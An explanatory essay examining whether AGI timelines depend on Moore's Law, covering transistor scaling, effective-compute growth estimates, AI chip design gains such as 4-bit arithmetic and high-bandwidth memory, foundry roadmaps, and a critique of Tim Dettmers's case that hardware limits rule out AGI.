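# Does the arrival of AGI depend on Moore's Law? Hardware limits, algorithmic progress and competing timeline models

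## What Moore's Law says and how it enters AI forecasts

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on an economically made computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny electrical switches used to build a chip's circuits, and for decades, fitting more of them on each chip made computing faster and cheaper. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the work humans do across nearly all fields. Moore's Law matters to AGI forecasts because developers improve AI systems largely by using more computation, and several well-known forecasts estimate how much computation AGI would take and when somebody will be able to afford it.

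AI progress comes partly from better chips, but developers also buy more chips each year, and researchers find algorithms that achieve more with each chip. Shrinking transistors has become slow and expensive, which might delay AGI or prevent it. How much the end of Moore's Law would matter depends on how much each source of progress contributes and whether one can replace another.

### What Moore claimed

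Gordon Moore was director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor when he published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He argued that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. Past a certain point, though, defects ruin so many of the larger chips that the cost per component rises again. So at any given time, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each. Moore estimated that this number was 50 in 1965, said it had been doubling roughly every year, and extrapolated to 65,000 by 1975. He based his trend line on only five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

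Ten years later, by then at Intel, Moore broke the trend into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, or 640 together. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in circuit and device design, as engineers gave less of the surface to insulation and wiring and more to working components. That source was nearly exhausted, and he expected at most another factor of four from it, so he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. His figures support this, since larger chips and finer lines alone would have doubled the count every 1.7 years over those 16 years.

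The two-year version became the standard one. The engineer Carver Mead named it "Moore's Law", and chipmakers planned their work around it, which helped it come true. AI forecasters now apply Moore's method to their own field by splitting a growth rate into factors that multiply together and asking which of them will stop contributing to growth.

### Four trends under one name

People use "Moore's Law" for at least four trends, which moved together for decades and have since come apart.

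The first is transistor density, the number of transistors in a given area. An essay from about 2023 in the magazine Asterisk found that density was still growing exponentially on the best chips available at any price.

Cost per transistor, which is closer to what Moore had in mind in 1965, has a much worse record. According to the same essay, it stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre generation of chips, and later rose to levels last seen around 2005. Those figures come from a single consultancy, International Business Strategies, so they deserve some caution.

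Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, stalled earlier. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) put growth in single-processor performance at about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and only about twofold per decade afterwards, even as the number of transistors per chip kept rising. In June 2014 Intel announced a processor with a base clock rate of 4.0 gigahertz, which a writer at Semiconductor Engineering judged only marginally faster than an Intel chip from 2004.

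The trend that matters most to AI developers is price-performance, the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar of chips buys. Speed is measured in FLOP/s (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, per second). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that price-performance has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, averaged over the AI chips sold each quarter. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, about as fast as Moore's Law before it slowed. Price-performance hardly grew until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

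The claim that Moore's Law is dead can be true of speed, arguable for cost per transistor and false for computing per dollar in the same year.

### Dennard scaling and its end

Clock rates stalled because of heat. For three decades smaller transistors had not meant hotter chips, and Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) had explained why in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ, lower its voltage by κ and raise the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ, the current also falls by κ. Power is voltage times current, so the power each circuit uses falls by κ². The circuit's area also falls by κ², so power per unit area stays the same. Its delay falls by κ. With κ at 1.4, a typical step between generations, engineers could fit twice as many transistors into the same space and run them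 1.4 times as fast on the same power. Dennard's team tested the rule by building transistors at κ = 5, and the electrical behaviour of the small devices matched that of the large ones once the team rescaled the axes by five.

They also reported an exception. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier that should stop them. Lowering the voltage lowers that barrier but not the chip's temperature. According to the National Research Council, each 100-millivolt cut in the threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor turns on, multiplies the leakage by about ten. This hardly mattered while thresholds were near 800 millivolts. By the 90-nanometre generation, in the early 2000s, leakage had begun to add noticeably to the power consumption of whole chips, and manufacturers nearly stopped lowering voltages.

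If voltage doesn't fall, a transistor that is 1.4 times smaller and runs 1.4 times faster draws as much power as its predecessor. Twice as many fit in the same area, so the heat from that area doubles. Air cooling can remove only about 130 watts from a chip. Designers therefore held clock rates roughly flat and used the extra transistors to put several processors on a chip, working in parallel.

Most software of the time ran one step after another, so it gained little from additional processor cores. Training a neural network, by contrast, consists mainly of multiplying large matrices, which divides well among thousands of processors. The end of Dennard scaling therefore did less damage to AI than to ordinary programs, although it left power consumption as a lasting constraint.

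### What counts as AGI

AGI has no definition as exact as a transistor count, and definitions differ mainly over whether it must do physical work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, defines it as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, excluding robotics. A stricter definition would also require AI to do the work of plumbers and nurses. Several forecasting models instead forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system might count as AGI on cognitive tests well before it had such an effect.

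In September 2026 the lack of an agreed definition of AGI led to a public dispute. OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he offered no definition, and Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more guarded. He thought the company had reached AGI, which he defined as systems generally smarter than humans, but he left others to judge.

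ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, declined to make the claim. It had published scores for Astra of 99.9% with supporting software designed by OpenAI and 62.7% with the foundation's own standard software. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence for AGI. Another round of puzzles would probably not settle the question, because the two sides have never agreed on what a system would have to do to count as AGI.

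Under Huang's definition, AGI arrived while computing per dollar was still growing at close to Moore's pace, so a later slowdown cannot affect its date. If AGI instead means AI that can do nearly all human work, forecasters still have to estimate when it will arrive and consider how fast computing will grow in the meantime.

### From chips to effective compute

Forecasters connect chips to AGI through training compute, the total number of operations that a developer spends on training one model. Asterisk gives it as training time, times the number of processors, times the peak speed of each, times utilization, which is the share of peak speed that a real job achieves. Put in terms of money, the same quantity is:

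*training compute = spending on chip time × computing per dollar × utilization*

Algorithms come in through a second line:

*effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency*

Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at its peak and rents for $2 an hour. A dollar buys half an hour, or 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at peak speed. A developer who spends $100 million at 40% utilization gets 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. If training methods have become three times as efficient since some base year, matching the run with that year's methods would take about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the run's effective compute.

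Both lines hold by definition and become useful once measured growth rates are put in. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020. Dividing by the 1.49× for price-performance leaves about 3.4× a year for spending and utilization together, close to the 3.5× that Epoch AI reports separately for the growth of training costs. The 5× and the 1.49× cover different periods, so the match is reassuring. Utilization contributes little, having risen about 1.1× a year among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates. Over the longer period since 2010, Epoch AI also attributes most of the 4.4× yearly growth in training compute to spending.

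Researchers commonly estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, based on how much less compute newer models need to match older ones' performance. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15× a year.

Since the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the total logarithm is a fair measure of its contribution. Growth of 15× a year is 1.18 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Better chips contribute 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 15% of the total. If price-performance stopped improving and the other factors kept growing at the same rates, effective compute would grow about 10× a year instead of 15×.

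Genewein and colleagues similarly multiply 1.5× for hardware, 2.5× for investment and 3× for algorithms to get 11.25×, which they round down to 10× to be conservative.

| Yearly growth (share of the total on a log scale) | Epoch AI's figures, with 3× for algorithms | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.49× (15%) | 1.5× (17%) |
| Spending, including any change in utilization | 3.4× (45%) | 2.5× (38%) |
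| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× (41%) | 3× (45%) |
| Effective compute | 15× | 11.25× |
| Effective compute with computing per dollar frozen | 10× | 7.5× |

The two columns agree closely on chips and differ on spending. Genewein and colleagues describe the whole stock of AI hardware over a decade, while Epoch AI's 5× a year describes the largest training runs since 2020. The compute used in a single run can grow faster than the stock if developers train for longer, and Epoch AI finds that training times have grown by about 1.4× a year. That would account for most of the gap, though the periods do not quite match. The figure for algorithms is less certain than it appears in either column. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates as high as 6× a year, which would raise Epoch AI's total to 30× and lower the share of chips to 12%.

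How these rates affect the arrival date depends on how much more compute AGI needs. Suppose, for illustration, that it needs a thousand times the effective compute of today's largest runs. If effective compute grows 15× a year, developers would reach that level in about 2.6 years. If price-performance stopped improving, they would reach it in 3.0 years, about five months later. The freeze lengthens the wait by about 17% however much compute AGI needs.

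That modest figure assumes that spending keeps more than tripling every year. Chip improvements matter more if budgets stay flat. Effective compute would then grow about 4.5× a year with improving chips and 3× without them. If chips stopped improving, the same thousandfold gain would take 6.3 years instead of 4.6, a delay of about 20 months.

### What the identity leaves open

These calculations change one factor and hold the others constant, but the factors may not be independent. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which require chips. If computing stopped getting cheaper, the same money would buy fewer experiments than if prices had kept falling. Algorithmic progress might then fall below 3× a year, in which case the freeze would remove more than 15% of growth.

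Other links work in the opposite direction. Developers who cannot buy better chips may buy more of the old ones. AI systems that take over part of AI research could improve algorithms faster on existing chips, and Genewein and colleagues think this loop could in principle make growth faster than exponential, at least until frictions slow it. The end of Moore's Law would also be less severe than a freeze in price-performance. If Asterisk's figures are right, computing per dollar has kept rising for years after transistors stopped getting cheaper, so some of the 1.49× must come from other improvements.

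A deeper uncertainty is whether more effective compute will lead to AGI at all. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency at levels of performance that models have already reached, so their results are weak evidence about higher levels. The scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020 implies that ten times the compute lowers a language model's prediction error by about 11%, but Asterisk concedes that it is hard to say how such a drop affects what the model can do. Genewein and colleagues allow for a wide range of outcomes. Capability might rise in proportion to effective compute and so grow exponentially, or each equal gain in capability might require multiplying compute again, which would make progress far slower.

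The capability gained from a given increase in compute can also change. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. The pace for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. Faster growth in training compute is not the obvious explanation, because Epoch AI gives a single growth rate of 5× a year since 2020. A forecaster who had extrapolated from non-reasoning models alone would have expected less than half the gain that followed.

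## How AI chips kept improving as transistor scaling slowed

Chip designers have kept increasing computing power per dollar, even though transistors may have stopped getting cheaper. They built circuits specifically for AI's main operation, matrix multiplication; used numbers with fewer bits; joined several pieces of silicon into one processor; and put fast memory next to it. Designers can repeat some of these changes in every chip generation but can make others only once, so a forecaster who extends the past growth rate needs to know how much each change contributed to it.

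### What the price-performance figure measures

The growth rate of 49% a year for computing per dollar comes from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI added up the peak speed of the AI chips that companies sold and divided the total by what buyers paid, in 2025 dollars:

*performance per dollar = Σ (speed of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)*

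A chip that takes a large share of spending therefore counts for more in the average than a better one that few people buy. Speed is measured in bit-operations per second, which is operations per second times the number of bits in each number. Multiplying by the number of bits prevents a chip from scoring twice as high merely because it handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, that is 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar. The average over all sales rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² in the three years.

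The 90% confidence interval, 36% to 66% a year, reflects the scatter among twelve quarters, but those quarters include only one big change of generation, the move to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, and three years of data can't show how regularly such jumps occur. Sellers' profits also affect the measure. Google's TPU v6e, a chip that Google designed for its own use, delivers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, a recent Blackwell model. But Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's high margin. If competition cut that margin, performance per dollar would make a one-time jump.

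A comparison over nine years gives a similar growth rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, or a little under 50% a year. The factor of 200 somewhat overstates the improvement. In 16-bit operations alone, the two generations differ by a factor of about 130 in Epoch AI's hardware table. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) notes that the GB300 is about three times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic as at 8-bit, where the normal ratio is two. This probably explains the gap between 130 and 200.

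Older estimates of growth in price-performance are lower, mostly between 30% and 40% a year. One appears in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024). An earlier study by Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for graphics chips in general, or 33% a year, and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, or 40%. Differences in method account for at least part of the gap. In one older series, Epoch AI followed leading chips at their release and counted the price of the whole server, dividing the price of an eight-chip Nvidia machine by eight. This can dilute the gain, because the other parts of a server may improve more slowly than the chips. Epoch AI also adjusted that series for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry, but used consumer prices for the new one. The new series covers a much shorter period,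 which ends with the Blackwell jump.

### How much came from smaller transistors

Comparing Nvidia's V100 (2017) with its B200 (2024) shows how much transistor density has contributed to gains in peak speed. A chip's peak speed equals its silicon area multiplied by the number of transistors per square millimetre and the speed obtained from each transistor. The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications, except for the B200's area, which assumes that each of its two dies (separate pieces of silicon) measures about 800 square millimetres.

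| | V100 (2017) | B200 (2024) | Growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 125 trillion | 2,250 trillion | 18× | 1.53× |
| Silicon area | 815 mm² | about 1,600 mm² | 2.0× | 1.10× |
| Transistors per mm² | 26 million | 130 million | 5.0× | 1.27× |
| Operations per second per transistor | 5,900 | 10,800 | 1.8× | 1.09× |

Speed per unit of area grew about 1.39× a year, with density contributing 1.27× and better design only 1.09×. Even in years when people were declaring Moore's Law dead, the higher density from smaller transistors supplied about 56% of the total gain in speed on a log scale, while extra silicon supplied 23% and design 21%.

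If speed per area grew 1.39× a year and computing per dollar grew 1.49×, the price of a given area of silicon must have fallen by about 7% a year. This estimate is rough because the two rates cover different years, but it makes another large, unidentified source of progress unlikely.

The table deliberately leaves out the large gains that came from adding special circuits for multiplying matrices and from using shorter numbers. Both chips have these circuits, and the table counts only 16-bit operations. Del Sozzo and colleagues include the gain from matrix circuits. Among 102 Nvidia data-centre chips released between 2007 and 2025, they found that 16-bit speed grew 62% a year, or 41% a year per dollar before adjusting for inflation. They used matrix-circuit speeds for chips that had them and 32-bit speeds for early chips that had no 16-bit hardware. Epoch AI puts growth in 16-bit speed at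 only 36% a year and counts the gains from matrix circuits and shorter numbers separately. Del Sozzo's figures describe what customers gained over those 18 years, but they are a poor basis for extrapolation because the gain from introducing matrix circuits can't be repeated.

### Gains that designers can make only once

Matrix circuits reduce the energy a processor spends on handling instructions. According to a widely used set of estimates for older chips, handling one instruction takes 20 to 40 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1. A processor that handles a separate instruction for each multiplication therefore spends nearly all its energy on the instructions. Graphics chips had already reduced this waste by applying one instruction to many numbers at once. The matrix unit that Nvidia introduced in the V100 went further by multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices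 and adding a third in one clock cycle, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions. It also used each number it loaded four times. The V100's matrix units were about four times as fast as its ordinary cores on numbers of the same length.

Later versions handle larger matrices, with diminishing returns. If an instruction has 30 picojoules of overhead and performs 64 multiplications, the overhead adds about 0.5 picojoules to the 1.1 that each multiplication uses. Eliminating it would cut the total energy by less than a third.

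Using shorter numbers gave a larger gain. Multiplying them takes a smaller circuit and less energy (3.7 picojoules at 32 bits, 1.1 at 16), and they take up less memory. As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 16, then 8 and now sometimes 4, and by that rule a chip is about eight times as fast at 4 bits as at 32.

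Neural networks tolerate lower precision because small errors in individual numbers tend not to change the result much, but at 4 bits the errors are no longer small. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) explains how Nvidia's 4-bit format limits them. The format can represent only fifteen values, from −6 to 6, while a typical list of numbers in a neural network mixes tiny values with a few very large ones. If the whole list shared one scale factor, making room for the large values would cause most of the others to round to zero. Nvidia's format therefore divides the list into blocks of 16 numbers and stores a separate scale factor for each, so a large value reduces precision only within its own block. Storing the scale factors brings the total to about 4.5 bits per number.

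Nvidia has reported good results with 4-bit numbers. When it converted the language model DeepSeek-R1 from 8 bits to 4, the model's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 81 to 80, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 89 to 91. Pretraining a 405-billion-parameter model was 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. The details of the format matter, since an industry-standard version with one cruder scale factor for every 32 numbers needed 36% more training data to reach the same accuracy. Nvidia's researchers were testing the company's own hardware, so independent results might be less favorable, but DeepSeek and OpenAI have both released models with most of their parameters in 4-bit formats.

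Smaller number formats can provide little further gain, since a 2-bit number has at most four values. Huang and colleagues describe a system that stores past video frames in 2 bits, but this saves memory and does not speed up the multiplications. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink common formats further, and Del Sozzo and colleagues call it implausible that such gains will continue. They also argue that the rate of progress Nvidia claims, often called Huang's law after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, is nearly twice the true rate because it mixes formats from 16 bits down to 4.

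Most of the easy gains from specialising chips for AI are now gone. Moving from 32-bit arithmetic on ordinary cores to 4-bit arithmetic on matrix units raised peak speed roughly 30-fold. Developers can still gain some speed from the last step, from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, because many models use 4-bit numbers for only some of their parts.

### More silicon, closer memory and faster links

Designers can repeat other steps, such as using more silicon, for as long as customers will pay for them. A lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon with light, can expose only a limited area at once. This reticle limit caps the size of a single die. Nvidia's largest chips had nearly reached it by the early 2020s, so its Blackwell chips join two dies with a connection fast enough for software to treat them as one processor. The Blackwell B200 performs 2.2 times as many 16-bit operations per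 second as the earlier H100, mostly because it has twice as much silicon.

This approach can be extended much further. TSMC (2026), the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, already makes packages with a total area of 5.5 reticles. It plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 stacks of memory. For 2029, it plans a 40-reticle version that would fill most of a wafer.

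Bigger packages raise speed per processor much more than speed per dollar, since ten dies cost about ten times as much as one. Defects ruin large dies more often than small ones, a problem Moore described in 1965, so a manufacturer can save some money by making several small dies, discarding the bad ones and joining the rest. Short connections inside a package also use less energy than long ones between packages. But each die draws power, and Nvidia's most powerful chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025.

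Memory has moved into the package as well. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies beside the processor, with far more connections than ordinary memory. When Nvidia adopted it in 2016, the top bandwidth of its data-centre chips (the rate at which their memory can deliver data) rose from 333 to 732 gigabytes a second within a year. Since then HBM bandwidth has grown about 27% a year. Memory makers can add more layers, but this makes the memory more expensive. Asterisk put the most advanced HBM at $120 a gigabyte in about 2023, against $3 for ordinary memory. Tall stacks also trap heat, which makes memory cells lose their data sooner. The memory then has to refresh them more often, which produces more heat.

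The links between processors have improved too. A large AI model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split it among many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results at every step. Nvidia's GB200 racks link 72 processors at high speed, and Google's clusters have grown from 256 chips with its second-generation TPU to 9,216 with its seventh. TSMC is now putting optical connections inside the chip package and expects them to use half the power of plug-in optical modules, with a tenth of the delay.

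Peak speed per dollar reflects hardly any of these gains in memory and communication. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total 8-bit computing speed of the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6× in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that also includes memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6×. The price-performance series therefore probably understates recent progress in running agents.

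### The memory wall

Engineers put so much effort into memory because chips calculate far faster than memory can supply them with data, and the gap has been widening for years. They call this the memory wall.

Part of the problem is that fetching data takes much more energy than computing with it. A 16-bit multiplication takes an estimated 1.1 picojoules, compared with about 10 for reading a number from a small memory on the chip and 1,300 to 2,600 for fetching one from memory outside the chip. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs only about a quarter of the energy of conventional memory modules for each access, but that is still hundreds of times the energy used by the multiplication. A chip can therefore run efficiently only if it uses each number many times before fetching another.

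Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing speed. Nvidia's P100 could perform about 26 operations for every byte its memory delivered. Nvidia's latest Blackwell chip, with a bandwidth of about 8 terabytes a second, can perform about 310. Across all Nvidia's data-centre chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth grew 23% a year while 16-bit speed grew 62%.

Whether this matters depends on the calculation. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations and requires reading or writing 3*n*² numbers, so the chip can perform about 2*n*/3 operations per number. A 16-bit number occupies two bytes, so the P100 needed 52 operations per number to stay busy, which matrices with about 80 rows provide. The new chip needs about 620, which requires about 930 rows. The matrices in large training runs are often bigger than that, so training can still keep the chip reasonably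 busy.

Generating text depends much more on how fast a chip can read memory. To produce one more word for a single user, the chip has to read all the model's parameters but performs only about two operations with each. At that ratio, the new Blackwell chip would reach roughly 0.3% of its peak speed. Companies reduce this problem by serving hundreds of users together, so that the chip can use each parameter it reads for all of them. But the chip also has to read the stored context of each conversation, which users can't share and which grows with every word.

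More on-chip memory would help, because reading from it takes little energy. But memory circuits have shrunk more slowly than arithmetic circuits in recent generations, so designers who want to keep the same ratio of memory to arithmetic have to give memory a growing share of the silicon. Memory already took up 44% of Google's second TPU, compared with 39% for arithmetic.

An article in Asterisk from about 2023 concluded that the memory wall might nearly halt AI scaling, because memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold in 20 years while computing speed had grown 90,000-fold. It calculated that training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040 if developers let the time lost to memory no more than double. Training compute has instead grown about fivefold a year, so it would have passed the 2030 limit within a year.

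The calculation wrongly limited a whole training run to the growth in bandwidth of a single memory device. Developers who add chips also add memory, and each chip handles part of the traffic. According to Epoch AI, the combined bandwidth of all the AI chips shipped since 2022 is growing 4.1× a year, although demand for HBM has still exceeded supply. FlashAttention, a software method that computes one of the main steps in a language model with fewer memory accesses, tripled the training speed of the small model GPT-2. The memory wall makes computing more expensive and peak speeds misleading, but so far it hasn't stopped training runs from growing.

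### What the foundries plan

If transistor density supplied more than half of the growth in chip speed, the plans of the foundries that manufacture chips are a good guide to what comes next. TSMC's current leading process is N2, which was due to enter volume production in late 2025. Its successor, A14, should follow in 2028. TSMC promises that A14 will be up to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use up to 30% less power at the same speed, and that its logic circuits will be more than 20% denser. But by July 2026 the company's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was putting the density gain at nearly 20%, according to TrendForce (2026). He also said that it now takes five to seven years to develop such a process and bring it to high volume.

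A13, which TSMC plans for 2029, is a smaller step still, saving 6% of the area of an A14 design. A12, due the same year, delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wiring on the front. A cheaper update of N2, planned for 2028, improves density by only 2% to 3%. A16, an earlier process that also delivers power through the back, has slipped to 2027, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reports.

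Together, TSMC's A14 and A13 processes would raise transistor density by about 28% between 2025 and 2029, or 6% a year, compared with 27% a year from Nvidia's V100 to its B200. At the slower rate, density would take about 11 years to double.

The slowdown may not fully affect AI chips at once, because they use older manufacturing processes than the most advanced available. Nvidia made Blackwell on a version of TSMC's older 4-nanometre technology, so its designers can still move to the 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre generations. Power efficiency is also improving faster than density. Cutting the power needed for the same work by 30% allows about 43% more computing from the same electricity, which matters when a data centre's power supply is limited.

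Two technologies could restore faster growth. The first is ASML's "high-NA" lithography machines, whose wider optics can print lines about 40% finer than the previous model's. Wccftech's *TSMC Maps Out A13 “1.3nm” & A12 “1.2nm” Nodes For 2029* reports that TSMC is reluctant to use them because of their cost. The second is stacking transistors on top of each other, which Asterisk says could double density. TSMC describes both A14 and A13 as nanosheet processes, which layer thin sheets of silicon within each transistor but don't stack the transistors themselves. Asterisk also reported that Intel was working on new materials that could increase density tenfold by 2030, a far larger gain than any in TSMC's plans.

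If transistor density grew 6% a year while chip design and the price of silicon kept improving as before, computing per dollar would grow about 24% a year, half its recent rate. With spending and algorithms still improving at their current rates, effective compute would grow 12.5× a year instead of 15×. These figures are rough, but a slowdown like this is more likely than a complete freeze and would delay AGI by less.

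Even slow progress takes a growing amount of research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates the number of researchers working on chips by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew steadily at about 35% a year, but the estimated number of researchers rose 18-fold. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by about 7% a year.

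By that measure, Moore's Law lasted as long as it did because chip sales paid for the industry to keep hiring. AI companies now account for much of the growth in those sales. If their spending levelled off, they would buy fewer additional chips, and chips might also improve more slowly. Any such slowdown would probably come several years later, with phone makers still paying for part of the research.

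## Whether physical limits on chips rule out AGI

Most forecasters who worry about chips expect a slowdown to delay AGI, but a few writers think it rules AGI out. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, makes this case in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025. He knows the hardware well, having made his name with methods for running language models on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

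### Dettmers's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Moving data costs more than calculating with it. Smaller transistors make calculation much cheaper, but they do far less for the wires and memory that supply the data.
2. Graphics chips reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Since then they have gained only from features that designers can add once, such as 16-bit numbers, matrix circuits, high-bandwidth memory and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.
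3. Linear progress needs exponential resources. Each equal step in quality takes several times as much as the step before.
4. Improving chips used to supply those resources at a roughly steady cost. They no longer do, so the cost of each step now multiplies.

Dettmers concludes that AI has "maybe one, maybe two more years" of scaling left before further gains become physically infeasible. He expects developers to gain a little more from how they connect whole racks of chips, but thinks those gains will also run out in 2026 or 2027.

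His definition of AGI includes physical work as well as mental work. He doubts that robots will be able to do the physical work, because they also improve only with exponentially more data, and data from the physical world are too expensive to collect. This objection would hold even if transistors kept shrinking forever. Anyone who defines AGI by cognitive tasks alone, as Genewein and colleagues do, can set it aside and consider only the limits on chips.

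Dettmers does think AI is useful. In January 2026, he wrote that agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) should produce more than 90% of code and text.

Brian Chau had made a similar case soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He argued that AI hardware had improved so fast because engineers switched from general-purpose processors to specialised chips, and from automatically translated programs to low-level code written by hand for machine learning, and that neither switch could be repeated. He expected progress in hardware, algorithms and data to flatten within ten years and put the chance of AGI by 2043 below 5%. Chau was right that the gains from specialisation run out, but he thought that shrinking transistors had contributed little. Higher transistor density supplied more than half of the gain in speed between Nvidia's V100 and B200.

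An optimist had already argued against such pessimism in 2021 on three grounds: people had been announcing the end of Moore's Law for decades while density kept to its trend, engineers could still stack circuits in many layers, and the brain proves that matter can be arranged far more cleverly than in any chip. Past false alarms are a reason to be careful with new ones, but they don't show that the current one is false. The optimist also expected density to reach about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028. The B200 has 130 million, and nothing in TSMC's plans suggests an eightfold increase.

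### The cost of moving data

Dettmers is largely right about data movement, since fetching a number from off-chip memory takes at least hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it.

He overstates the case in two places. He calls the arithmetic circuits on a modern chip trivial in proportion to the memory, but arithmetic took up 39% of Google's second TPU, although that is an old design. He also writes that the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay along a plain wire, because a longer wire has both more resistance and more capacitance (the charge it takes to raise its voltage), but the energy grows only in proportion to the length.

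Even in his version, the premise implies only that computing is expensive, not that there is a limit to it. The memory wall hasn't stopped training runs from growing so far.

### Whether chips peaked in 2018

Epoch AI found a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar between Nvidia's P100, released in 2016, and its GB300. That is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's claim of a peak in 2018. But the P100 had no circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, so Dettmers could attribute part of the gain to their addition, which is on his list of features.

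Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is a fairer baseline because it already had matrix circuits and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI also measures speed in bit-operations, which cancels the usual gain from shorter numbers. On that measure, the A100 offered 0.63 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, while the GB200, which reached buyers in late 2024, offered 1.76 times. Performance per dollar therefore rose 2.8-fold in about four and a half years, or 26% a year, and none of the features on Dettmers's list explains that gain.

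Other figures give his claim more support. Price-performance grew only 6% a year between early 2023 and mid-2024, when buyers had no new generation to move to. When it introduced its hardware database, Epoch AI put growth in raw operations per second at around 20% a year, with matrix circuits and shorter numbers accounting for the rest of the gain in speed. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that clusters of the older Hopper chips (the H100's generation) are "highly competitive" with Blackwell clusters in performance per dollar. These findings suggest that buyers gain less from a new generation than its peak speed implies. Still, growth of 20% a year doubles speed in under four years, so it is hard to say that chips have peaked.

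The premise is stronger as a forecast. Number formats have almost no room left to shrink, and TSMC plans much smaller density gains than it used to deliver. If Dettmers had written that chips would improve at half their recent rate from now on, most of the evidence would have supported him.

### Exponential resources

The claim that linear progress needs exponential resources fits the record of language models quite well. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by a roughly constant 14 points a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold each year.

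The resources needed for any fixed level of performance, however, keep falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of a given score drops by a factor of 5 to 10 every year. They also warn that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came only from using more expensive models. So advancing the frontier does take more and more resources, as Dettmers says, but the same performance becomes much cheaper within a year or two.

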